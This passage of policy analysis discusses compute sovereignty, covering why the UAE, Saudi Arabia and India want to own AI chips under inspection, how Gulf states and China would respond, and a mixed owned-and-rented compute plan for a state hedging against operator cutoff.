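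The UAE, Saudi Arabia and India all want chips under their own control and have the money to buy them. Letting them own chips in exchange for inspections is the only arrangement likely to last with these governments, because the others would not give them that control. Gulf states could not easily refuse inspections on principle, since they already report to Washington, but they would want the same rules for their neighbours. China would accept inspections only if the United States did too. The other arrangements also offer China the least, since Belfield excludes it from the joint project and American rules keep it out of the foreign-run sites.

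Most countries would do best with a mixture of owned and rented computing power. The state that now rents 50,000 H100-equivalents could buy 10,000 for its most sensitive work, for about €230 million, and put them on a register. It could rent the remaining 40,000 from two or three operators with different home governments. If one operator cut off the state, it would lose at most half of its rented capacity, and its hospitals and ministries would keep running on its own machines.
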